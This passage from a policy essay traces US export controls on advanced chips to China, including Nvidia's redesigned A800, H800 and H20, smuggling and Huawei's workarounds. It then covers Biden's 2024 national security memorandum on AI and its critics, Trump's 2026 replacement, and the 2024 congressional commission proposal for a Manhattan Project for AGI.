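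The limits on people were the most unusual part. A "US person", meaning an American citizen, a permanent resident, an American company or anyone in the United States, now needed a licence to help a Chinese plant develop or make chips above the thresholds. This included repairing the plant's equipment, even if every machine was Japanese or Dutch. BIS used powers that Congress had granted to stop Americans from helping with nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, reasoning that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons. This stretched a rule about weapons to cover an entire industry. Under its reasoning, an engineer who services equipment for making ordinary computer memory might be supporting a missile programme.

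Finally, BIS extended its reach abroad with the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. Almost every advanced chip factory in the world uses American software or tools. A factory in Taiwan that made a chip above the thresholds for a customer in China therefore needed a licence from BIS, even though the chip never entered the United States. BIS also required a Chinese firm that designed such a chip with American software to get a licence before sending the design abroad for manufacture.

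BIS wrote one version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, one for supercomputers, and one for 28 named Chinese organisations that it had already restricted between 2015 and 2021. The 28 include seven national supercomputing centres, several universities, and AI companies such as SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. BIS said ordinary controls would do little against these organisations because many supercomputer parts that use American technology are made outside the United States.

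### Earlier measures

Most of these methods dated from President Trump's first term. In April 2018 BIS barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone equipment, after finding that it had misled officials about how it had punished staff involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. Trump soon lifted the ban in exchange for a $1 billion fine and new management, but the episode showed how heavily a large Chinese firm could depend on American parts.

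BIS next targeted the telecommunications company Huawei, adding it to its list of restricted organisations in May 2019. Huawei could still buy chips from factories abroad, so in 2020 BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule to cover it. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, stopped supplying Huawei that September. In October 2022 BIS applied the same approach to all of China.

In December 2020 BIS restricted SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and adopted a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. This left a large gap, because most chipmaking machines can also produce older chips and so are not uniquely required for new ones. The 2022 rule closed much of the gap by basing restrictions on which chips a plant made, regardless of what else the machines could make.

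The measure that probably mattered most was a Dutch restriction on exports of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, not any American rule of that period. These machines print the finest patterns on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. American officials pressed the Dutch government not to let ASML ship one to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and the Dutch let the company's export licence lapse in 2019. No Chinese chipmaker has received an EUV machine from ASML.

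The Biden administration inherited most of its tools but applied them more broadly. BIS had previously restricted individual companies, ZTE for breaking the law and Huawei and SMIC because of what it believed about them. In October 2022 it applied similar restrictions to China as a whole, and a Chinese company could do nothing to earn an exemption.

### The A100 and the A800

BIS defined the chip thresholds arithmetically, so anyone with a specification sheet can check a product against them. A chip needs a licence only if it reaches both a processing limit and a data-transfer limit. The processing limit is 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The data-transfer limit is 600 gigabytes a second, added up across the chip's connections to other chips, excluding its working memory.

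According to Nvidia's specifications, the A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 624 × 8 = 4,992. At 16 bits it performs 312 trillion, which again gives 4,992. Nvidia also advertised a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data, but BIS told companies to ignore it. The links between A100s run at 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 therefore narrowly reaches both limits and needs a licence.

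Within five weeks of the controls, Chinese computer sellers were advertising the A800, a replacement for Nvidia's A100 chip. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) described it as the first reported attempt by an American firm to make an advanced processor for China under the new rules. According to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*, the A800 appeared from a Chinese distributor's specification to be compatible with the A100, except that its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. Its processing score was the same as the A100's, at 4,992, but its data-transfer rate was below the rules' threshold, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

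Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. The wording mattered because BIS had also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600. The company had strong reasons to move fast. In August 2022, when officials first restricted its best chips, it warned investors that about $400 million in quarterly sales was at risk (Fortune, 2023). Nvidia later made the same kind of change to its newer H100 and sold the result in China as the H800.

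Slower links delay the training of large models, which runs on thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results. The processors sit idle until the data arrives. But good engineers can reduce the amount of data that has to move, and slower links make little difference when a finished model runs on a few chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the model that made it famous on 2,048 H800s.

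BIS probably included the data-transfer test to spare video-game processors, which calculate quickly but transfer data to other chips slowly. But Nvidia could reduce a chip's data-transfer speed without slowing its calculations, so for about a year Chinese companies could legally buy chips with all of the A100's processing power.

### The 2023 and 2024 rules

Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, describes two new rules that BIS announced on 17 October 2023 and brought into force a month later. In the chip rule, BIS dropped the data-transfer test, so a score of 4,800 was now enough on its own, which brought the A800 and the H800 under the controls. BIS also introduced a measure of density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that companies could not avoid the controls by selling many small,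 efficient chips in place of a large one. It extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries, and to firms with Chinese parents wherever they operate, to stop chips from reaching China through other countries.

The companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered more chipmaking tools, including some of ASML's older lithography machines. The Dutch and Japanese governments had introduced their own controls by then. Before that, Chinese factories could replace some American tools with ones from other countries, as Reinsch's doubts about the allies implied.

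Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, with a performance score of 2,368. Under the 2023 rule, chips that scored at least 2,400 could need a licence or an official notification, depending on their performance density.

| Chip | Processing score | Links (gigabytes a second) | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
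| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free to sell | Free to sell |

The H20 was much worse than the H100 for training models, but it had faster memory, which suits it to running them. In its next update, on 2 December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor, along with 24 more types of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 organisations to its restricted list. Huawei needed high-bandwidth memory for its own AI chips and could not easily get it in China. But the restriction did not cover memory already built into a finished processor, so Nvidia could go on selling the H20.

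In these rules BIS tightened its tests and extended its lists, but it never raised the 4,800 limit to keep up with new products. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, and its B200 about 36,000. A chip just under the limit would have nearly matched Nvidia's best chip in 2020, but would have had less than a seventh of the processing power of its best in 2024. By keeping the limit fixed, BIS put Sullivan's policy into practice without mentioning the policy.

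### What happened to China's chip supply

Chinese companies stocked up before each new rule took effect. They ordered billions of dollars' worth of A800s and H800s before the 2023 rule, and large amounts of high-bandwidth memory before the 2024 one. They also stockpiled factory equipment. In October 2025 a House committee on China reported that Chinese firms had bought $38 billion of tools from the five largest toolmakers in 2024, two-thirds more than in 2022. Most of those sales were legal, and the controls did not stop China from building chip factories.

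Smugglers supplied more chips, between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, according to estimates in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which gave a middle figure of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it. Prosecutors have better evidence for smaller amounts. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had shipped, or tried to ship, at least $160 million of Nvidia's restricted chips. California's attorney general subpoenaed Nvidia in November 2026 in an investigation into whether its advanced chips had reached China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

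Huawei got around the foreign direct product rule on a larger scale. Gregory Allen, whose 2017 article had helped start the talk of a race, later worked on AI at the Pentagon and then moved to CSIS. In March 2025 he reported that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei's AI chips, which Huawei had ordered through other companies. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits, and each Huawei 910C uses two. If the number is right, a single enforcement failure gave Huawei enough dies for about a million of its best chips.

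China has made far fewer AI chips than the headlines about Huawei suggest. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Analysts think Nvidia sold about a million H20s in China in 2024. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and some private estimates of Huawei's output were several times higher, partly because they counted dies from TSMC. Even those estimates put Huawei far behind Nvidia.

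SMIC surprised many people in 2023 by making a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone without EUV machines. It printed each layer in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and ruins more chips. By the end of 2025 SMIC had improved on that process but still did not match what TSMC had been selling since 2020. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who had worked on the controls, calculated in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. The later figure relies on the companies' published plans, which both may miss. Chinese engineers had also built a prototype EUV machine by early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation, but it had not yet produced a working chip.

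Whether the controls cost American companies as much as Reinsch feared depends on the company and the year. Nvidia's sales in China rose to about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, largely thanks to chips it had designed around the rules. When the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 that April, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. By October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that its share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. But Nvidia still had enough money for research, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make. Its annual research spending rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion in the two years after the rule. A company without a worldwide boom in demand might have fared worse.

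The strongest evidence that the controls worked comes from buyers. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. After Washington allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than the H20, companies applied to sell 3.4 million H200s and similar AMD chips to China by May 2026, according to congressional records reported by EconoTimes. Applying is easy, so that figure may overstate demand, but it would probably be much lower if Huawei could meet China's needs.

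Critics of the controls can point out that China did not collapse as an AI power and that its models stayed fairly close behind America's. They argue that Washington gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei when most had preferred Nvidia, which created the customers a Chinese chip industry needed. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips dominated the home market by August 2026. But market share is a doubtful measure of the controls' effect, because the Chinese government was itself admitting only limited numbers of Nvidia's H200s. Local chips could therefore take most of the market without matching Nvidia's in quality or output. Beijing had also been subsidising its chipmakers for years before 2022 and would have continued even without the controls.

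On balance the controls widened the gap in chips, as Sullivan intended, though slowly and with large leaks. The limits on manufacturing equipment contributed more than the thresholds for finished chips, which Nvidia twice designed around. The most valuable equipment limit, on EUV machines, dated from 2019. Much less is known about whether the controls achieved the aim BIS stated in the rule. No public evidence shows that they have weakened China's nuclear programme, autonomous weapons or surveillance, all of which can run on fewer and older chips than a company needs to train a leading AI model.

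### The policy after Biden

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration extended the chip controls to most of the world. Under its "AI diffusion" rule, 18 close allies could buy almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China remained shut out. Trump's officials announced in May that they were withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. They changed course on China several times. They stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). That December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing score, in return for a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review, and by May it had approved more than 879,000 of them. Some were for Alibaba and Tencent,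 which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. But in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the policy again with a rule against Chinese AI firms using advanced American chips remotely. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule as protection for "America's lead in the AI race" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

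## How did Biden's October 2024 memorandum combine AI safety with American leadership?

The Biden administration used chip controls to try to keep advanced computing from China, but it still had to decide how the American military and intelligence agencies should use the AI that American companies were building. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, dealt mainly with civilian uses. In it, he used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government, and he gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks. He also told his staff to draft a separate memorandum on national security, which he issued as NSM-25 on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election.

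### Three objectives and an unnamed rival

In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden set three objectives, in this order:

1. Lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
2. Harness powerful AI, with appropriate safeguards, for national security.
3. Keep building a stable and responsible framework for governing AI internationally.

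In the memorandum, US leadership in AI meant building the best systems, using them in government, and shaping the rules that other countries follow. Biden wrote that the country should judge its success by its part in developing global norms as well as by the "preeminence" of its technology.

Biden warned that if the government did not act with "responsible speed", "it risks losing ground to strategic competitors". Giving up the technological edge, he wrote, would harm American security and "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide". If an American lead protects people's rights abroad, then staying ahead is itself a kind of safety policy, and the memorandum's aims of safety and leadership hardly conflict.

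The claim depends on the limits that American agencies accept, because an American lead does little for human rights if those agencies use AI to watch or punish people unfairly. It also leaves out accidents, which can happen in the leading country as easily as in any other. Biden did acknowledge that AI could cause unintended harm. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary, former Pentagon official Paul Scharre singled out that line as significant because so much of the memorandum is about the danger of falling behind.

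Biden did not name China in the memorandum's public text. He wrote of "strategic competitors", "foreign states" and "foreign actors", and put further material on adversaries in a classified annex. But his officials did name China. On a call with reporters on 23 October, one of them warned of a strategic surprise by "rivals, such as China", according to the White House transcript. When Sullivan presented the memorandum at the National Defense University the next day, he repeatedly named China. He said that American firms were competing head-to-head with Huawei, and that China was raising its science budget by 10% a year while Congress had let civilian research funding fall. He ended by telling the officers they would "win the competition for the 21st century".

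The memorandum only partly frames AI as a race. Biden wrote of a "head start" and of competitors "working hard to catch up", but he set no date by which anyone would win. He also did not say how large the lead was, but he gave the National Economic Council 180 days to assess the competitive advantage of American AI companies.

Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of CSIS thought allies were an important audience for the memorandum. They wrote in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* that some allied governments had found the military reasons for the 2022 chip controls too weak to justify such a large change in trade policy. Those governments could see from NSM-25 that Washington had a larger reason: it considered the most advanced AI strategically critical in itself. Sullivan had already said much the same in 2022.

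### People, power and secrets

Biden made it a national security priority to bring foreign AI experts to the United States. He told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to "use all available legal authorities" to attract them, and gave his staff 90 days to look for ways to process visas faster. One idea was to narrow the grounds for a "secure advisory opinion", an extra security check that can hold up a scientist's visa. The NSCAI had wanted both more foreign talent and stricter vetting. Biden gave more weight to talent but kept "all appropriate vetting". He could not create more permanent visas by memorandum, so Sullivan asked Congress to "staple more green cards to STEM diplomas".

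Electricity posed the same difficulty on a larger scale. Sullivan said that the country risked falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years. Allen and Goldston pointed out that the country had about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity, so adding even 200 would expand it by about a sixth. Biden told the White House chief of staff to coordinate faster permits for data centers, power plants, transmission lines and fiber cables, in keeping with the government's climate goals. But Congress controls the money, and state and local governments issue many of the permits. Janet Egan warned in the CNAS commentary that energy delays at home were already encouraging investment in data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

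The orders on espionage concerned what Biden called "critical technical artifacts", chiefly the weights of a trained model. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it. Biden ordered a review of intelligence priorities within 90 days and, within 180 days, a list of the most likely ways for foreigners to disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. He also told the committee that screens foreign investments to consider whether a deal would expose weights or training methods. In its summary, the White House promised to make spying on the AI sector a "top-tier intelligence priority" and to give developers timely warnings.

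These were all duties for officials. In the public text, Biden did not require any company to guard its model weights to a particular standard, and he put no limits on publishing them. Meta had released the weights of its largest model that July, and anyone in China could download them. Scharre argued that such releases were one reason Chinese developers were not far behind.

### Voluntary tests

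Biden made the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, the government's main contact for companies developing frontier AI models, general-purpose systems near the best available at the time. One official called the memorandum the institute's "formal charter". Within 180 days, the institute's staff were to try to test at least two models before release, if companies cooperated. They would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities.

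Other agencies were responsible for classified testing. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop rapid tests of whether a model could assist offensive hacking. The Energy Department had the same time to try to develop similar tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and then had to evaluate a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it.

The institute soon met its target. With its British counterpart, it published pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. But developers could refuse to take part, and the memorandum gave the institute no power to block a release. When a reporter asked on the background call whether the administration wanted to make such commitments compulsory, an official replied that discussions with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum was mainly about what the government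 would require of itself.

### Prohibited and high-impact uses

Those requirements are in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It covers AI in national security systems, the computer systems used for intelligence, military command and similar work. Officials kept the requirements separate so that a committee of deputy department heads could update them without a new presidential memorandum.

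The framework bans some uses outright and allows others, which it classes as "high-impact", only with safeguards. The line between the two is often fine:

| Subject | Prohibited | High-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Making the final decision on a person's status or asylum claim | Significantly influencing that decision |
| Surveillance | Targeting people solely because they exercise their legal rights | Identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action |
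| Personal traits | Inferring religion, ethnicity or politics from biometrics alone | Classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or insider threat |
| Intelligence reports | Issuing analysis based only on AI without a sufficient warning | Using AI as the only means of producing finished analysis |
| Nuclear weapons | Removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to begin or end their use | Designing or testing sensitive nuclear materials or devices |

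Agencies also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimate. The framework deferred to the Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons. A reporter asked the officials about a United Nations proposal to ban such weapons, and about an American targeting system already in use in the Middle East. They cited the directive and a voluntary declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had signed.

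Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to compare the system's benefits with its risks, and drop the system if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks. It had to test the system in realistic conditions, check it for unlawful discrimination, and train operators not to trust it blindly. Where feasible, someone outside the development team had to evaluate the system. Agencies had 180 days to start following these practices.

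An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the practices, though not the prohibitions, for up to a year and could renew the waiver. The officer had to find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, do "exceptionally grave damage to national security", or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to the national security adviser within three days. Each department or group of agencies had to publish how many waivers it had granted and how many were still active. Privacy and civil liberties officers had to describe each waiver's scope, justification and evidence in their annual reports, as far as the protection of intelligence sources and methods allowed.

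Each agency's chief AI officer had to enforce the safeguards, decide when to lift them, and remove barriers to the agency's use of AI. This was an awkward combination, because an official responsible for getting AI into service has a motive to regard a safeguard that causes delays as an unacceptable impediment.

### Sullivan's case that safety is faster

In his speech, Sullivan answered the objection that the rules would slow agencies down. He claimed that ensuring security and trustworthiness "will actually enable us to move faster, not slow us down", because "uncertainty breeds caution". He argued that people who doubt a system is safe are slower to try it, adopt it and find new uses for it, and that good standards speed up adoption by removing that doubt.

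Adoption mattered to him because he thought a country could have the best models and still lose by failing to use them. Scharre likewise argued that the American lead "doesn't amount to much" if the best American laboratories are only 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones but the Pentagon is five to ten years behind private companies in adopting AI.

Sullivan cited the early railways as a precedent, saying that safety standards had let trains run faster by increasing "certainty, confidence, and compatibility". He did not name a standard, but the air brake fits his description well. Crews who could stop a train reliably could run it faster, and compatible brakes and couplers let companies exchange cars. But many American freight lines were slow to fit power brakes and automatic couplers until Congress required them in the Safety Appliance Act of 1893. The example is therefore a better argument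 for compulsory standards than for voluntary testing of frontier models.

Some of the framework's safeguards help the agencies that apply them, as when an intelligence agency checks that its translation software is accurate, but others mostly protect outsiders. If a system wrongly puts a traveller on a watchlist, the traveller is harmed and the agency may never discover its mistake. Checking for such errors takes time and may not make anyone at the agency more eager to use the system. The NSCAI's 2021 argument for "justified confidence" had the same weakness.

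Sullivan's argument about legal uncertainty was stronger. Allen and Goldston added that government employees often avoid new technology for fear of breaking rules they have never heard of. With a clear list of banned uses, they know they may consider the rest. An official on the background call said that the administration had already seen unclear rules lead to less experimentation, but gave no example. Even Daniel Castro, who thought American regulators were among the biggest threats to the country's lead, agreed that government-wide rules should help many agencies adopt AI. He wrote this in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology.

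But the waivers count against Sullivan's general claim that safeguards speed up adoption. They let agencies escape safeguards that impeded critical operations, so the drafters plainly expected that some would. Clear prohibitions impose little burden and probably do speed up adoption. Testing and bias checks slow a project at first, and are worth the delay only if they prevent a failure that would have done more damage. Sullivan gave no figures for either effect.

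### Objections from both sides

In a letter that July, three months before the memorandum, the Brennan Center (2024) and other civil liberties groups wrote that many national security programmes had never been meaningfully tested to see whether they worked, even before agencies added AI. They asked the White House to start from the rules it had already set for civilian agencies, and to make sure Congress and the public could understand how agencies were using AI.

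They got much of the first request and little of the second. Just Security collected nine experts' reactions, and several credited the administration with going further than it had to. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center found the safeguards broadly similar to the civilian ones and welcomed an addition on data quality. Her main complaint was that agencies would carry them out "almost entirely behind closed doors", and outsiders would not know which programmes came under the national security rules. She thought the privacy officers' reports on waivers might prove important, but she reserved judgment because such reports had often been sanitised and similar offices had failed to stop abuses at the Department of Homeland Security.

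Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that several bans were easy to avoid. An agency could not target people "solely" for exercising their rights, so it needed only to name a second reason, however vague. The ACLU said the agencies would be able to "police themselves", according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2024). Toomey also noted that people harmed by these systems had no right to be told or to seek a remedy. The drafters gave such protections to the government's own staff, but not to travellers on a watchlist. An agency that used AI in deciding to fire someone or refuse a security clearance had to tell that person, where the law allowed, and offer a human review where practicable.

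Ashley Deeks, a former White House lawyer, called national security AI a "double black box" because its algorithms are hard to interpret and the operations that use them are secret. She thought officials behave better when they must justify themselves to outsiders, and pointed out that the memorandum itself did not require any report to Congress. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council staff member, said intelligence agencies would be "grading" their own homework if they also ran the waiver process.

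When reporters raised risks of this kind on the background call, officials listed several protections. Agencies have to accredit systems before using them, they would begin with pilot projects, government lawyers were reviewing new legal questions, and the framework would change as problems appeared. Some of these checks would catch a faulty system, but all are internal, so they do not answer Deeks's point. The privacy officers' annual reports partly answer it, because under the 2007 law they also go to committees of Congress. But the officers work for the agencies themselves, and no outsider had to approve a waiver.

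Critics who wanted more speed had other complaints. Brandon Pugh of R Street, a free-market think tank, warned that China would not respect American guardrails and that the restrictions must not go too far. Sullivan had also said that rivals were unlikely to follow the same principles, but he concluded that Americans therefore needed reliable systems even more. Castro thought the administration was undermining its own policy by letting antitrust officials pursue the big technology companies and investigate makers of AI chips. In his speech, Sullivan indirectly addressed this complaint by describing a "healthy tension" between relying on these companies for a national lead and keeping markets fair, which he said the government could manage.

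Bill Drexel of CNAS doubted that the administration was backing the right technology. He wrote that many of the most transformative military uses of AI so far had little to do with frontier models, yet the memorandum concentrated on them. Sullivan had said that experts disagreed about whether AI would keep improving rapidly or soon level off, and that policy had to suit both cases. Drexel's criticism suggests that the drafters had prepared better for rapid improvement. Events since 2024 have supported their focus on frontier models, which now find flaws in software and break into test networks with little help.

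Mark Warner, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, backed the memorandum but asked the administration to work with Congress on a clearer strategy, according to Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024).

### Talking to the competitor

The officials who wanted to outcompete China were also negotiating with it about AI. Biden and President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on AI's risks. Experts from the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 for what Sullivan called a "candid and constructive initial conversation". The United States sponsored the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which passed unanimously in March 2024 with China among the co-sponsors. The United States then co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their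 AI.

Sullivan justified the talks narrowly, saying that the United States should always be willing to discuss AI with China "to better understand risks and counter misperceptions". He added that doing so did not lessen American concern about Chinese repression and disinformation. Such talks are consistent with competing hard, because rivals who both want to win can also want to avoid a war that starts because a machine, or an official reading its output, made a mistake.

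The most concrete result came three weeks after the memorandum, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In 2021, the NSCAI had recommended seeking such a pledge from China. A reporter asked Sullivan what had changed, since China had recently declined to sign a statement on military AI at a summit in Seoul. He said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was one.

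The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) records Sullivan's reasons. He saw a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. "You need to start somewhere," he said. He also defended the chip controls, which Xi had objected to that day, as limited to a very small share of trade.

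The Lima statement is narrower than the American rule. Under the framework, humans had to stay involved in actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, which would include much of the work of warning him about an attack. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. A leader could comply with their statement and still rely on an AI system that wrongly reported incoming missiles. The statement has some value as an agreed principle for further talks, but it did not commit China to any particular practice.

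Rosen thought that Sullivan's language worked against his diplomacy. She wrote that a promise to "win the competition for the 21st century" would not help build bridges to China. Xi's government still agreed to the nuclear statement within a month of that speech, so the language evidently did not prevent a modest agreement. It may be a bigger obstacle to agreements that would require either country to hold back. In September 2026 the Trump administration announced a new dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. That November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

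### After January 2025

Biden had 88 days left in office when he issued the memorandum. Almost every deadline in it was at least 90 days away, so he left most of the work to his successor. Only two groups of officials, one on buying AI and one on coordinating its use, had to start meeting before Biden left. The Republican platform had already promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, though Allen and Goldston thought Trump might cancel only parts of the memorandum, because he too wanted far more electricity for AI to compete with China.

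Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later ordered officials to review everything the government had done under it. In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which remained responsible for testing models with companies' consent. The memorandum stayed formally in force for more than 16 months after Trump took office.

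Trump replaced Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, on 5 June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he rescinded it "and associated guidance", and blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for depending on single suppliers. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House also complained about "ideological mandates". Trump gave no evidence that the safeguards had delayed any particular project. The charge about single suppliers also seems inconsistent with Biden's text, in which he told agencies to promote competition among vendors and make it easier for new companies to bid, although agencies may have done otherwise in practice.

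Biden, like Trump, ordered agencies to adopt the best models quickly, so Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) makes Biden sound more cautious than he was when it describes the change between them as a shift from governance first to speed first. Trump also kept several of Biden's policies, including testing systems before use, helping companies guard their technology against foreign theft, and hiring more technical staff. Like Biden, he wrote of "strategic competitors" without naming China.

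Trump dropped Biden's public list of prohibited and high-impact AI uses, along with the objective of building international rules. Trump's memorandum never uses the phrase "human rights", which Justin Hendrix, one of the experts in Just Security, had counted 22 times in Biden's. It does tell agencies to respect the Constitution and civil liberties, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that agencies would get little guidance on how to do so. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy and a classified annex.

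## Why did a congressional commission propose a Manhattan Project for AGI?

In October 2024 Biden told federal agencies to test, buy and protect the AI that private companies were building. On 19 November the USCC asked Congress for a much larger effort, a national programme to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs. Neither the NSCAI nor Biden had made AGI a national goal. The USCC proposed doing so while reporting that the United States was ahead of China in most of what AGI would require.

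### What the commissioners asked for

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations and lists the ten that the commissioners considered most important. The first of these is for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which the report defines as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

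All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, but they were voting on the whole document, which also covers Taiwan, the Middle East and unsafe consumer goods. The vote shows that none of them disliked the AGI proposal enough to reject the report over it, but it is little evidence of how strongly each of them supported the proposal.

The commissioners recommended two measures to Congress. The first was "broad multiyear contracting authority" and funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress usually votes funds a year at a time, so a company that builds something expensive for the government risks losing its customer the following year. The Pentagon can already sign some contracts for up to five years, but the law generally requires a stable design, which suits aircraft and submarines. Nobody has a stable design for AGI, so Congress would have had to write a looser rule.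 An agency could then promise to rent a data center for several years, and the owner could borrow against that promise to build it.

The second measure was a "DX rating" for items in what the commissioners called the AI ecosystem. Under the Defense Production Act, the Pentagon can give its orders priority over commercial ones, and DX is the highest priority. A supplier must generally accept a DX order, fill it before all others and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. The Pentagon reserves the rating for a few programmes, such as the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. If the AGI project needed transformers for a data center, an American manufacturer would have to deliver them before filling a city power company's earlier order.

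A DX rating changes who gets scarce goods first, but it does not create more of them. It also has no legal force over a factory in Taiwan, where TSMC made almost all of the most advanced AI chips. The Pentagon could have required Nvidia to supply the project first, but other American AI companies would then have waited longer. The rating would also help each program less as the Pentagon gave it to more of them.

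The commissioners did not say which agency would run the programme, what it would cost, when it should finish or who would own the result. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, told Axios in February 2025 that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". In May he estimated the cost at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion in today's money.

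It is a small sum compared with what companies were already spending. *Two Loops*, a USCC research paper (Luong, 2026), cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that four American technology giants invested at least $350 billion in 2025. That one year's investment is more than ten times Kuiken's upper figure. By 2024 several companies were trying to build AGI with their own money, whereas in 1942 no company was going to build an atomic bomb without the government.

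### How the idea reached the commission

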